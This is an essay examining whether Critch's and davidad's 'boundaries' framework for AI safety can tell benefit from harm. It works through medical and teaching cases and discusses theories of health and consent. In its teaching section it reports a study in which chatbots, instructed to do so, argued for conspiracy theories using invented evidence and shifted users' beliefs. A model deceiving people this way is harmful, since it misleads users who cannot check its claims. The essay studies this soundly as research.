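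If frequency does decide what is ordinary, familiar cruelty is excused. Suppose that someone in an institution poisons 63 of every 64 healthy people as they sleep, and that an ordinary model has learned from life there. The model predicts that people will wake up ill, so each further poisoning adds almost no error. If somebody locks the poisoner out and a sleeper wakes up healthy, which the model gave a 1 in 64 chance, the error rises by almost 6 bits. The rescue therefore counts as piercing the boundary, while the poisoning does not.

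A defender could take the ordinary model from people in general, since most people do not live in such a place. This handles rare abuse, but not abuse that is common everywhere, such as belittling a child or wearing down a spouse, which also comes in through hearing. The defender could instead take the model only from people whose boundaries are intact, but then we would have to know who has been pierced before we could define piercing.

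Nearly everything affects people slightly, so there is also a question of degree. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asked how much of a toxin one may feed someone before it counts, giving as examples the carbon dioxide in one's breath, a little ethanol, and a lot of ethanol. Prediction error varies by degree, since breath is ordinary and a litre of spirits is not, but it doesn't determine where harm begins. Custom seems to partly determine that. In the discussion where davidad gave his rulings, one contributor thought that people who are distracted by talk should mostly become less distractible, but that society has agreed to blame anyone who blows an air horn in someone's ear.

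### Through the senses or around them

Lawyers and philosophers have also argued about whether changing a mind directly, with a drug or an electric current, is worse than changing it through the senses. In *Neural and Environmental Modulation of Motivation*, Douglas reports that the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel find it puzzling that the law forbids touching another person's body without consent but leaves people largely free to interfere with another's mind. They distinguish direct interventions, which bypass psychological processes, from indirect ones, which people perceive and which then pass through the mind. In their view, shopkeepers may design their shops as they like, even though the design changes what visitors think and want, but may not secretly spray visitors with the hormone oxytocin.

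Bublitz further defends the distinction between direct and indirect interventions in *Why Means Matter*. Direct interventions reach the brain by routes other than perception, and the person receiving them usually has less control over them and less chance to resist. Bublitz recommends that the law prohibit direct interventions without consent, with few exceptions, and presume that indirect ones are permissible, especially when they are exercises of free speech. The distinction can't be between the mental and the physical, since everything that changes a mind changes a brain. Bublitz grants that even talk therapy has its first effect as a physical process in the brain, in a passage that Focquaert and Schermer (2015) quote with approval in *Moral Enhancement*. The distinction depends entirely on the causal path, which Critch's four parts are supposed to describe.

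Under the philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle, the means of changing a mind are morally irrelevant, and only the effect on the person matters. He argues that indirect influences, which the mind processes psychologically, can destroy self-control just as much as direct ones, which bypass that processing, and that some direct interventions are harmless. He also thinks that for the foreseeable future indirect influences will threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply, so the distinction isn't useful even as a rule of thumb.

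In the earlier *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy defends the idea that mental states extend beyond the skull, and concludes that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just for being internal. If he is right, a notebook that someone relies on as a memory is inside the person's boundary, and altering an entry is comparable to altering the brain. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of the parity principle that depends on this idea and substantially modifies the other version. The boundary theorist need not settle this dispute, since Critch sorts things by what controls them and not by where they are, but must still decide whether the notebook is inside the boundary.

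Douglas tests the distinction with three invented prisons. In the first, the superintendent announces that the corridors will be sprayed with a visible, scentless substance that reduces extreme aggressive impulses by changing brain activity and has no other significant effects. In the second, a spray stimulates the prisoners' immune systems so that they don't pass on a virus, but it does nothing for their own illness. In the third, the superintendent has the corridors painted a soothing green, and the sight of the walls reduces aggression as much as the first spray does.

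Douglas expects many people to object more to the calming spray than to the antiviral one, although both enter the body to the same degree. So the objection must be partly about interference with the mind. Yet he expects that many will not object to the green walls at all. He asks what makes the calming spray a worse interference with the mind than the green walls.

The spray and the paint both bypass reason, so that can't explain why the spray seems worse. The prisoners don't calm down by reasoning about the color of the walls. The paint works through perception, but Douglas can't find a good explanation of why that should matter. The prisoners can see the spray as well as they can see the walls, and they can't observe the process that calms them in either case. Resisting the paint would mean keeping their eyes shut, and resisting the spray would mean wearing a gas mask, so he stipulates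 that the two are equally hard to avoid. The spray still seems worse. He leaves three options: the spray's effect on the mind is no worse than the paint's, the paint is seriously objectionable too, or there is a difference that nobody can satisfactorily explain.

Infiltration ignores the mind. It gives the paint a score of zero, because the paint works through the eyes, and it can give both sprays the same positive score. Davidad's definition may do better. If the ordinary model describes people's beliefs, desires and conduct but not their antibodies, the calming spray disrupts its predictions and the antiviral spray hardly does. That matches the reaction Douglas expects, and nobody has to ask the prisoners what they want. But the match depends on how much detail the modeler includes, and an immunologist's model could reverse it.

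Critics also disagree about how much familiarity matters. Crutchfield, in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, argues that new devices for reading and altering minds are not relevantly different from ordinary, frequent intrusions, and that protecting one person's freedom of thought undermines other people's use of theirs. Under Davidad's measure, frequency is a reason to permit ordinary intrusions. Crutchfield's argument can also be used against them, because if an advertisement and an electrode do the same thing to someone, the advertisement may be worse than people have assumed.

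Douglas, in *Protecting Minds* (2026), has since drawn the line elsewhere. He defends a right against some influences that change mental states by processes insensitive to the reasons for and against the change. Drugging someone's brain without consent is the clearest infringement, but subliminal images can also infringe the right, and so can loot boxes, the chance-based prizes in computer games that condition people to keep playing. The right therefore covers only some of the influences that arrive through the perception channel. To make the same distinction, a boundary measure would need some account of what a reason is as well as a list of channels.

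### Two paramecia and a virus

Critch's proposal depends on who opens the boundary. In his example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, may exchange DNA because each one's own decision rule opens its boundary. If Alex had forced its way in, Bailey's rule would have played no part in the crossing.

This is hard to state in the formalism. A decision rule depends only on the interior and the two channels, and Critch points out that it can describe a system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. But Alex's DNA enters Bailey's interior from outside, and Bailey's prior state need not reveal which genes Alex carries, so Bailey's decision rule has to predict wrongly when the DNA enters. The exchange can therefore accord with the rule only in the sense that the rule predicts the opening of the gate. One could treat the open gate as part of the perception channel, but then nothing has bypassed perception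 and there is no crossing to excuse. On either reading, the test depends only on who opened the gate, whatever came through it.

Lakin wrote that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets some of them in. He asked whether an infection is a boundary violation, and whether taking in a nutrient is one too. He didn't know how to distinguish the two without referring to preferences. By Critch's test they look alike, since the cell's own machinery admits both.

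A defender could judge a crossing by what happens afterwards. Critch's definition of a living system requires decisions that keep the system going. A cell taken over by a virus stops making its own decisions, while a fed cell continues to make them. An observer can check this difference without attributing wants to the cell. But this test ignores whether the cell let the nutrient or virus in. A nutrient injected by force would pass, and so would a dormant virus until it became active.

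Fraud is the human equivalent of the virus. A buyer believes a seller's lies and pays for a car that doesn't run. His decision rule worked throughout and led him to pay. A victim's decision rule also keeps working when a mugger demands his money or his life, and he sensibly hands over the money.

In Critch's mathematics, a decision rule has access to the environment only through the perception channel. If an honest seller and a fraudster give the buyer exactly the same sights and sounds, his interior, perceptions and actions are the same in both cases, so either both sales obey his rule or both break it. We therefore can't distinguish the fraud from the honest sale by saying that it broke his rule to pay for a working car. A reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* conjectured more broadly that nearly any condition on the membrane alone will either let damage through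 or forbid so much that it causes damage itself. The reader had only an informal counting argument, and defined damage by the preferences of the being inside, which a defender of such a condition needn't accept. The point about fraud is narrower but doesn't need that definition.

An unconscious patient poses the opposite problem, because there is hardly any decision rule to follow. Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital unconscious after a car crash. If the test requires that her own decision rule open the boundary, a lifesaving operation is a violation, and so is a drip. If it requires only that nobody override a decision of hers, the operation passes, but so does stealing her kidney. A reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* raised a gradual version of this problem with babies, who acquire boundaries over years, and dying people, who may slowly lose them.

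### Consent under another name

The decision rule may only ever have been a formal name for consent. *Acausal normalcy*, in which Critch considers which norms very different civilisations might share, defines respecting a boundary as approaching it in ways "gated on the consent" of whoever is on the other side. *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* describes his idea as relying on consent and using only channels that were "endogenously opened", meaning opened from within. Critch also recommends the Belmont Report, the American code of ethics for research on human subjects, as a model of how a powerful non-human institution should treat people. The report calls for informed and voluntary consent, which requires much more than a running decision rule.

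The two ideas differ in the case of paramecia, which have a decision rule but presumably can't consent to anything. A purely mechanical test could therefore be useful in its own right, and an observer could apply it to a bacterium or a firm. It rules out an injection given to a sleeping stranger and allows many things that people do together willingly, but it also allows fraud and threats. To exclude those, the test would have to account for what the person understood and what the alternatives were. It would then be a theory of consent and would require all the knowledge of people that such a theory needs.

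One critic of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* expected any definition of a membrane to reduce the framework to "implied consent". A narrow membrane would leave easy ways to destroy someone without piercing it, while people would have to pierce a membrane wide enough to prevent that all the time. The critic concluded that the membrane would add nothing to consent. Another reader wasn't convinced that this holds for every possible membrane, and noted that the critic had asserted it without a step-by-step argument. That objection seems right, but Critch's own wording moves towards consent as soon as he talks about respect.

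Boundary protocols are meant to fill in what the decision rule leaves out. Lakin understood Critch's view to be, roughly, that finding and following the protocol makes cooperation with other agents safe, and davidad thought this summary was about right. A surgical patient's decision rule isn't operating under anaesthetic, but it was the day before, when she signed a consent form. A protocol would apply that earlier consent to the operation. It would have to settle what counts as opening the boundary, how long it stays open, and what may come in, since consent to removing an appendix doesn't cover removing a kidney.

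Computer security has something similar. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* mentions systems in which a program can read or change a resource only if it holds the right encryption key. It also mentions the principle of least privilege, by which each program gets only the access it needs. Such rules can be exact because an engineer has listed the resources and decided which program needs what, whereas a patient's list would have to come from what she meant when she consented.

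Another obstacle is that Critch's formalism uses a single clock for the whole world. Protocols depend on the order of events, since a surgeon must ask before cutting, but Davidad called a global clock clearly inadequate and preferred to record only which events causally precede which others. He could not fill in the mathematics of protocols himself and hoped that Critch, perhaps with others at a workshop planned for April 2024, would write down some indications. Davidad could not attend, and the participants turned mainly to ideas from control theory, the mathematics of keeping a system near a target. A formal theory of protocols does not seem to have followed.

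## Medicine: survival and normal function as tests of benefit

An observer could judge whether an influence helped a patient by looking at what happens afterwards, since how it got in and who allowed it don't show whether it helped. After a good operation, fewer things may get in from outside, the patient may live longer, and the organs may work as they do in other people. An observer can check these results without asking the patient anything, so each could serve as a test of benefit that doesn't depend on preferences.

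### One crossing to prevent others

The simplest change is to keep infiltration as the unit and add it up over many years. An intervention would then be good if it lowered the total number of bits that ever get into a person. Lakin's idea of minimising net violations was roughly the same. Vaccination makes this approach attractive, because one injection is given to keep out something worse.

In an example with invented numbers, an injection lets in 5 bits and an infection lets in 200. One in 10 unvaccinated people eventually catches the disease, compared with one in 100 vaccinated people.

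| Course of events | Bits let in now | Bits expected later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Vaccine | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Jab with an empty syringe | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Sealed in a sterile room | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The vaccine and the empty syringe puncture the arm in the same way, and infiltration is no different at the moment of injection. Their totals, however, differ by 18 bits.

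The result depends on how one combines the moments, which Critch left open. An average over a fixed period gives the same ranking as the total. With the maximum, the vaccine fails because the injection's 5 bits all arrive in one moment, whereas the risk of infection, spread over thirty years, adds only about 0.002 bits on any one day. A discounted average can also give the wrong result. If the disease usually strikes forty years later and the discount is 5 per cent a year, the 18 bits saved count as less than 3 today, fewer than the injection's 5.

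The invented numbers also make the vaccine look better than it should. Infiltration counts only what an observer couldn't have predicted from the person's present state. Once a virus is inside, its multiplication and the damage it does over the following week add no bits, so an infection scores only for the virus's arrival. Many vaccines prepare the immune system to deal with a virus rather than stop it from arriving. A vaccinated person may therefore let in nearly as many bits as before, plus those of the injection. Whether vaccination passes would then depend mostly on how much less virus other people breathe out.

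Cancer is a bigger problem for the test. If a tumour begins with a copying error in a cell's DNA, no bits enter the body at any stage. If it begins with tobacco smoke, the smoke brings in some bits, but the tumour's later growth adds none. Leaving the tumour alone scores zero from now on and cutting it out might score 50, so the test counts the operation as a harm, even though the patient dies without it.

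Davidad accepts this limit. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes him as saying that his plan could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because preventing cancer deaths would conflict with preserving boundaries. The plan only has to make humanity's survival very likely, so he thinks it needs little ethics built in. That is fair given this goal, since cancer doesn't threaten humanity's survival, but it gives up on using the measure to distinguish cancer surgery from a knife attack.

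The same post says davidad wants to protect boundaries at several levels of the AI's model of the world. A defender could argue from this that leaving an invasive tumour alone would no longer score zero, because the tumour pushes into the tissue around it and crosses the boundaries of healthy cells. But tumour cells have membranes too, and chemotherapy destroys enormous numbers of these cells. The observer must already rank the patient above the tumour to get the right answer. Leventov expected such conflicts between boundaries at different levels and doubted that any single rule could settle them.

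The sterile room has the lowest total in the table. Its walls affect the occupant only through the senses, so building them adds nothing to the total, and afterwards there are no germs, falls or bites. Even the food can score zero if every meal is the same, because identical meals carry no information. An early death also lowers the total, because nothing more can enter a person who has died. Averaging over the years a person lives would stop the measure from favoring some killings, but it would still favor the sterile room.

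Adding up bits across several people causes a further problem. Killing one infectious traveller might prevent thousands of infections and so lower the total. Lakin's discomfort about drifting towards utilitarianism seems justified here.

### Helping the patient go on existing

A test based on survival would rank the patient above the tumour without referring to what the patient wants, and Critch's formalism already includes survival. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines a living system partly by the requirement that its decisions keep it going as a system of that kind, which Critch admits is somewhat circular. A viability test would use this requirement as a standard of benefit, so a crossing would help if it left the system better placed to go on existing. The relabelling argument doesn't rule out such a test, because illness can lead to death in a way that health doesn't, whatever one calls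 them.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define viability for any physical system, from a rock to a person. They wanted to know which of the information a system has about its surroundings is meaningful to that system, without assigning it a goal from outside. Their answer is the information that helps keep it in existence. They measure viability at some later time as negative entropy:

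V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over every state x that the system might be in at that time, and p(x) is the probability of each. Greater certainty about the system's state means higher viability, because very few arrangements of a body's atoms are alive. For the bacterium *E. coli*, one estimate is about one arrangement in 2^46,000,000, so a bacterium whose atoms could be in almost any arrangement is almost certainly dead.

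The value of information is then the viability lost by scrambling it:

Value = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

To find the scrambled figure, one breaks the correlations between system and environment, lets both run on, and measures viability at the same later time. In one of their examples, birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If the birds were moved to random forests, more of them would die within the year, so their information has a high value. Moving rocks between fields hardly changes how many crumble, so their information has almost no value. The value can also be negative, as with a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it, because the bacterium would do better if its information were scrambled.

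We can judge a treatment the same way, by comparing viability with it and without it. But negative entropy is a poor proxy for being alive. Suppose we record only whether each patient of the healer and the poisoner in the earlier model is alive in the morning. The healer's patients have an 87.5 per cent chance of survival and a viability of −0.54 bits. The poisoner's have a 62.5 per cent chance and a viability of −0.95 bits, so the measure correctly ranks the healer higher. But a poisoner who kills everyone scores zero, the highest possible viability, because the outcome is certain.

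Kolchinsky and Wolpert correct models as coarse as this one by adding the entropy inside each state. Death then scores badly, because a decaying corpse can take many more arrangements than a living body. But a body frozen solid would still score well. They acknowledge that a system with low entropy may still be unlikely to be in a state in which it can maintain itself. They also note that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the measure doesn't guarantee that a system keeps its identity. One could instead use the probability of being in a self-maintaining state, but someone would have to specify those states, which is extremely hard even for *E. coli*.

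### How long a forager lasts

*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) avoided these difficulties by using expected lifetime as the measure of viability. Its simulated forager moves across a field at constant speed, burning fuel as it goes. It turns towards food it senses, eats whatever comes within reach, and dies when its fuel runs out. The researchers added noise to the sensor, so that the forager turned somewhat to one side of the food or, at the highest setting, in a random direction. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

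Noise had almost no effect on lifetimes up to a critical level, beyond which they dropped sharply. The critical level depends only on the ratio of the forager's reach to its sensing range. If it can reach half as far as it can sense, its aim can be off by up to 30 degrees on either side and it will still get the food. About 2.6 bits of information about the direction of each item are then enough, and further precision is nearly worthless. The curve had the same shape for median lifetime as for average lifetime, and when the foragers searched by wandering at random.

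Expected lifetime is a sensible test of benefit for much of medicine. Removing an inflamed appendix or a tumour lengthens life, and a stabbing shortens it. But a viability test can miss a lot. Because part of the forager's curve is flat, somebody could ruin most of the sensor's precision without shortening the forager's life. If deafness didn't shorten a particular person's life, then by this test an attacker who deafened them would do no harm, and a surgeon who restored their hearing would do no good.

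Researchers disagree somewhat about whether viability belongs to the system or to the person studying it. Sowinski and colleagues call it endogenous because it comes from the forager's own dynamics rather than from a utility function. Kolchinsky, who also worked on the simulation, and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function, along with the timescale and the line between system and environment, though they hope it may be possible to derive the function objectively. The model determines how long a forager survives, but nothing in it establishes that survival is what matters.

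Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend their focus on viability by arguing that a system must almost always stay in existence to achieve anything else, so viability captures a minimal part of nearly every utility function. This is a good reason to care about survival when we know nothing else about a system, but a weaker one when the system is a person who has said that something else matters more.

### People who put something else first

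Suppose a woman is bleeding heavily and refuses a blood transfusion because of her religion. Her chance of survival is 95 per cent with the transfusion and 60 per cent without it (both figures are invented). Another patient has the same injury and the same chances, but asks for a transfusion. Both transfusions score the same on the viability test, even if staff have to hold the first patient down.

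A defender could say that the woman should continue as a decision-maker, since Critch's definition is about decisions rather than biological survival. But this version also favours the transfusion, because forcing blood on her overrides her decisions for an hour, while death ends them for good. The defender could also count her faith as part of what has to continue, so that a transfusion destroys the system it was meant to save. That might give the right answer, but it depends on somebody deciding which of her characteristics she can't lose, and the obvious way to decide is to ask what she cares about.

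A hunger strike is harder still, because the striker threatens her own survival by refusing food she recognises. If she couldn't tell food from other things, she might eat some by accident, so her information has negative value for her survival, like that of the bacterium that swims away from food. By the survival test, force-feeding her through a tube counts as help.

Whether refusing food helps a hunger striker survive also depends on the timescale. Over an hour, it makes no measurable difference. Over two months it is likely to kill her, and over thirty years it might lengthen her life, if it gets her out of a prison where inmates die young. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that any timescale from about a tenth of a second to about 100 years could be appropriate for human beings, so their framework allows all these answers. The answer also depends on which system is being considered. Critch's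 boundaries can surround groups and nations, and a strike that kills the striker may help her movement survive.

In palliative care, morphine can relieve a dying man's pain without lengthening his life. If a crossing has to improve viability, the morphine fails the test, while a ventilator that adds a week of agony passes. If a crossing only has to avoid reducing viability, the morphine passes, but so does torture that leaves the victim's life expectancy unchanged.

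### Parts that work as they usually do

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed a more detailed standard, also intended to be value-free. He starts with a reference class, meaning organisms of the same species, sex and age group. A part's normal function is what it typically contributes, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. People are healthy if each of their parts is ready to perform its normal functions with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below typical efficiency.

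This account covers deafness because ears typically help people survive, even if a given deaf person lives just as long. A test based on expected lifetime could miss deafness. The account also covers cancer, such as a tumour in the pancreas that can grow for a long time before the patient notices, because the tissue it affects has already stopped doing its job. Boorse uses "disease" very broadly, following an American Medical Association list that includes gunshot wounds, drowning and "general crushing". An attacker who shoots someone therefore gives the victim a disease, and the surgeon who repairs the wound reduces that disease. The account thus separates ordinary surgery from assault by comparing bodies.

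Boorse did not offer his account of disease as a test of benefit. He holds that a condition can be a disease even if no one should treat it, and that a condition someone should treat need not be a disease. Short sight is a disease even if it keeps a man out of the infantry, and cowpox is one even if it saves a patient from smallpox. Using the account as a test requires an added rule, such as that an intervention is good if it improves function overall.

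"Overall" is hard to apply here because most treatments damage something. Boorse points out in *Goals of Medicine* that a surgical wound is itself pathology. *Limits to human enhancement* mentions bariatric surgery, in which surgeons alter well-functioning organs to treat type 2 diabetes. Boorse (2024) counts even one dead cell as a trivial piece of pathology in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, so almost any injection would add some.

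One could compare the gains and losses by their effects on survival and reproduction, the goals that define function. This would bring back the viability test with a second goal added, and the two goals can conflict. Removing a cancerous womb saves a woman's life but ends her fertility, and physiology provides no way to weigh one against the other. Physiology also doesn't determine which goals to use. Boorse says biologists could equally describe organisms as directed towards the survival of their species or their genes. He chose individual survival and reproduction because physiology textbooks seem to use them.

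### Normal for whom?

The best-known objection to Boorse's claim of neutrality is about the reference class. Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, imagines giving very heavy drinkers a class of their own. Their damaged livers would be typical of the class, and so would count as healthy. Boorse doesn't want that class, but he can't exclude it on the ground that its members are diseased, because we are supposed to use the classes to determine who is diseased.

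His paper describes a proper class as a natural one whose members share a uniform functional design. Kingma argues that these criteria don't pick out the classes he wants. If "natural" means common, short-sighted people form a natural class and queen bees don't. People with Down's syndrome are as uniform a group as men are, and genes produce the distinguishing features of both. Appealing to evolution doesn't obviously help either, since natural selection maintains sickle-cell anaemia as well as healthy traits.

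She then compares Boorse's theory with an invented rival, XST, which differs only in using sexual orientation as a further reference class. Under Boorse's theory, homosexuality is a disease because it interferes with typical reproductive function, whereas under XST it is normal for homosexual people. Kingma sees no empirical fact that could decide between the theories, and concludes that the choice is a value judgment.

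Boorse replied in 2014 that he was analysing a concept that medicine already has. The rival concepts, he wrote, "exist only in the minds of philosophers." He compared the dispute to one about whether "mare" means an adult female horse or an adult female mammal, which we settle by looking at how people use the word, without appealing to values. Werkhoven (2020), in *Health and Reference Classes*, agrees with Boorse that health can be free of values but finds this reply unconvincing, because doctors' usage might simply record what doctors have valued. He argues instead that values may have guided the original sorting of conditions into healthy and diseased, but the resulting theory still describes the two groups in purely physical terms.

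Medical usage is also less consistent than Boorse's reply requires. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, examines a disease in which bones become weak and break easily. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis in an old woman if her bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young women. They use young women as the standard for old men too, ignoring both age and sex. They do this because bones normally thin with age, so a comparison with other old people would miss many patients who are likely to break a hip.

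Boorse recognised that osteoporosis was a problem for his account. He considered judging all adults by the standards of young ones, which might be legitimate if old age isn't a separate stage in the human design, but he noted that this would make the menopause a disease. Binney's evidence seems to show that doctors choose reference classes to suit a purpose, but it is less clear that this undermines a boundary theorist's position. The risk of a fracture doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and a broken hip is a loss of function by any account.

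*Health as a Secondary Property* accepts that Boorse's choice of classes isn't objective but denies that this makes disease value-laden. This distinction is useful for a machine, because engineers could give it an arbitrary list of classes to apply without any information about what people want. But if they keep revising the list until the machine's results look right, the list will reflect their idea of what is good for people.

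A boundary theorist may not need reference classes for every judgement. Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, argues that Boorse's theory is fundamentally about comparing how efficiently parts function, and that the statistics only identify which level is healthy. One could judge a treatment by whether the patient's liver works better afterwards than before, even if the patient belongs to a class of heavy drinkers.

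This doesn't help with Kingma's other example. As she notes, Boorse repeatedly says that classing homosexuality as a disease doesn't make it bad or mean that anyone ought to treat it. A test of benefit drops that qualification. A machine that counted every gain in reproductive function as a benefit would count changing a gay man's orientation as one, whether or not he wanted it changed. Adding sexual orientation to the reference classes would prevent this, but we would be adding it because the verdict was wrong.

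### When people don't want normal function

Medical treatment usually restores or protects normal function, but contraceptives work by preventing a normal function, fertility. Boorse counts sterility as a disease, though he says it might be a blessing to the parents of a large family in a world without contraception. By the function test, a vasectomy is therefore an injury, and the loss of function is the same whether a man asks for the operation or the state sterilises him by force. If somebody secretly replaced a woman's contraceptive pills with sugar pills, her ovaries would go back to working normally, so the substitution would count as a benefit.

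Doctors do many things that treat no disease. In 1977 Boorse listed circumcision, cosmetic surgery, elective abortion and contraception, and noted that no medical text lists unwanted pregnancy as a disease. In *Goals of Medicine* he argues that such treatments are as old as the profession. Western medicine accepted contraception from the start if it began with the Hippocratic doctors. If it began in the later nineteenth century instead, its original treatments included pain relief in childbirth, although labour pain is normal. He even describes pain during surgery as a normal defence reaction, which means that an anaesthetic does a small amount of damage by the function test.

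In *Regarding the End of Medicine*, Kass was more willing to limit medicine to health. His list of doubtful uses of medicine includes vasectomies for family planning and cosmetic surgery that doesn't correct an abnormality or deformity. One can hold that view of the medical profession's purpose without thinking that a vasectomy harms the man who has it. But a measure of harm based on survival and normal function would count the vasectomy as harm, so a night watchman that relied on it would have to stop the surgeon.

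By these tests, cosmetic surgery on a nose that already works normally for breathing and smell is a minor harm, much like being cut by a stranger who leaves no lasting damage. The surgery improves no function, and the cuts count as pathology until they heal. Some patients may have a recognised disorder, since the American Medical Association's list includes minor deformities of the nose and ear, but Boorse treats those entries as anomalies because many such deformities don't interfere with any function.

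A kidney donor accepts a real loss. Jerome Wakefield, a critic of Boorse, counts a dysfunction as a medical disorder only if it harms the person, and he offered the donor's missing kidney as an example of a dysfunction that does no harm. Boorse answered in 2024 that medicine does classify the missing kidney as a disorder. Wakefield's criterion would excuse the donor's surgeon and presumably the one who performs the vasectomy. But Wakefield treats harm as an evaluative notion, and harm is what the boundary theorist set out to define.

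## Teaching: truth, evidence and what the learner can do afterwards

Most false beliefs don't shorten anyone's life, and a brain that holds one may be working normally. Survival and normal function therefore can't distinguish lessons from lies, though they partly distinguish surgery from injury. Infiltration can't either, because it is zero for lessons, lies and sermons, which all arrive through the eyes and ears. A boundary theorist who wants to allow lessons has to look at how the words change the listener. The simplest change to measure is how far the listener's beliefs have moved.

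### Arguing for and against a conspiracy

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 American adults discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those whose ratings fell between 25 and 75 continued. The chatbot then argued either that the theory was true or that it was false. Participants typically sent four or five messages before rating their confidence again. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false, so when the chatbot argued that a theory was true, it was nearly always misleading the participant.

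Study 1 used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily. In both, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. In Study 3, the instructions required the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Study 4 allowed invented evidence again and tested four newer models, three of which appear in the table.

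| Chatbot | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Study 2: ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Study 3: accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Study 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Study 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Study 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

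In Study 1 the two effects differ by about 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. A measure that recorded only how far belief moved would therefore give the misleading and corrective conversations about the same score. Participants' opinions of the chatbot would have been a worse measure, because they rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), thought it gave them more new information and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the misleading chatbot. Costello and colleagues call this kind of persuasion "truth-blind from the receiver's side", because people respond to claims that look like facts and can't check them mid-conversation.

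In Study 1, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Large changes were therefore more common in the conversations that corrected people, which is a problem for the view that large changes to the interior are harmful.

Study 4 also asked people to write a social media post about their theory, before and after the chat, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Hearing the case in favour had a much smaller effect. The share who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, neither quite statistically significant, and did not detectably change with Gemini. Costello and colleagues suggest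 that people are more careful about sharing something that might be false, partly because it could damage their reputation. So lies and corrections that have similar effects on people's beliefs can have different effects on what they say they would post. But if reputation is the reason, the difference would presumably shrink or reverse among people who admire conspiracy theorists.

Telling the model to use only accurate claims made it about two thirds less able to mislead people but left its ability to correct them largely unchanged. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Even when it did promote the theory, its effect was only 64 per cent of the unconstrained model's in Study 2. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in Study 4, usually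 argued against the theory it was supposed to promote even without the instruction to be accurate, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

The instruction worked because it constrained how the chatbot's claims related to the facts. Someone who looks only at the listener can't see that relationship.

### A pupil who learns everything backwards

Mutual information relates a person's beliefs to the world, but as with Ben and the coin, it is the same whether those beliefs are true or reversed. Suppose a course covers ten yes-or-no facts, and each answer is as likely to be yes as no. Anna learns all ten correctly, Carl learns the reverse of every one, and Dora learns nothing and guesses. Anna's and Carl's beliefs each carry ten bits of information about the facts, and Dora's carry none. In an exam, Anna gets ten right, Dora gets about five and Carl gets zero.

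The same thing happens with imperfect pupils. If a pupil is right about each fact 80 per cent of the time, the ten beliefs carry about 2.8 bits in total, the same as if the pupil were right only 20 per cent of the time. Mutual information measures how well an observer could infer the facts from the pupil's beliefs if the observer knew how reliable the pupil was. Anyone who knew about Carl's education could recover every fact by reversing what he said. Carl can't do this himself, because he doesn't know that his teacher taught him the opposite of each fact.

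To measure truth, one has to match each belief with the state of the world it is about. This can be done through what people expect to see, as when somebody lifted Ben's cup. Carl, who believes the ice on a pond is thick, expects to walk across it but falls in. Surprise, the log₂(1/q) used earlier for davidad's models, can measure how far such expectations were wrong, without anyone needing to know what the person wants. A pupil who was 99 per cent sure of an answer has a surprise of about 0.01 bits if it is right and 6.6 bits if it is wrong.

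Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI system should not act in ways that are expected to increase the error in any of the factual beliefs on which a person's preferences depend. They suggest measuring this error with tools such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person gave and what happened. The rule covers factual error, not moral disagreement, and they advise caution where reliable evidence is limited.

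This is progress for the boundary theorist, since it separates the teacher from the liar without using preferences. But the machine now needs knowledge of the subject being taught. To protect a pupil from a bad history lesson, it needs some knowledge of history, and somebody has to decide what counts as good evidence about the past. Disagreements over that are disagreements about facts, which the theory already had to allow for.

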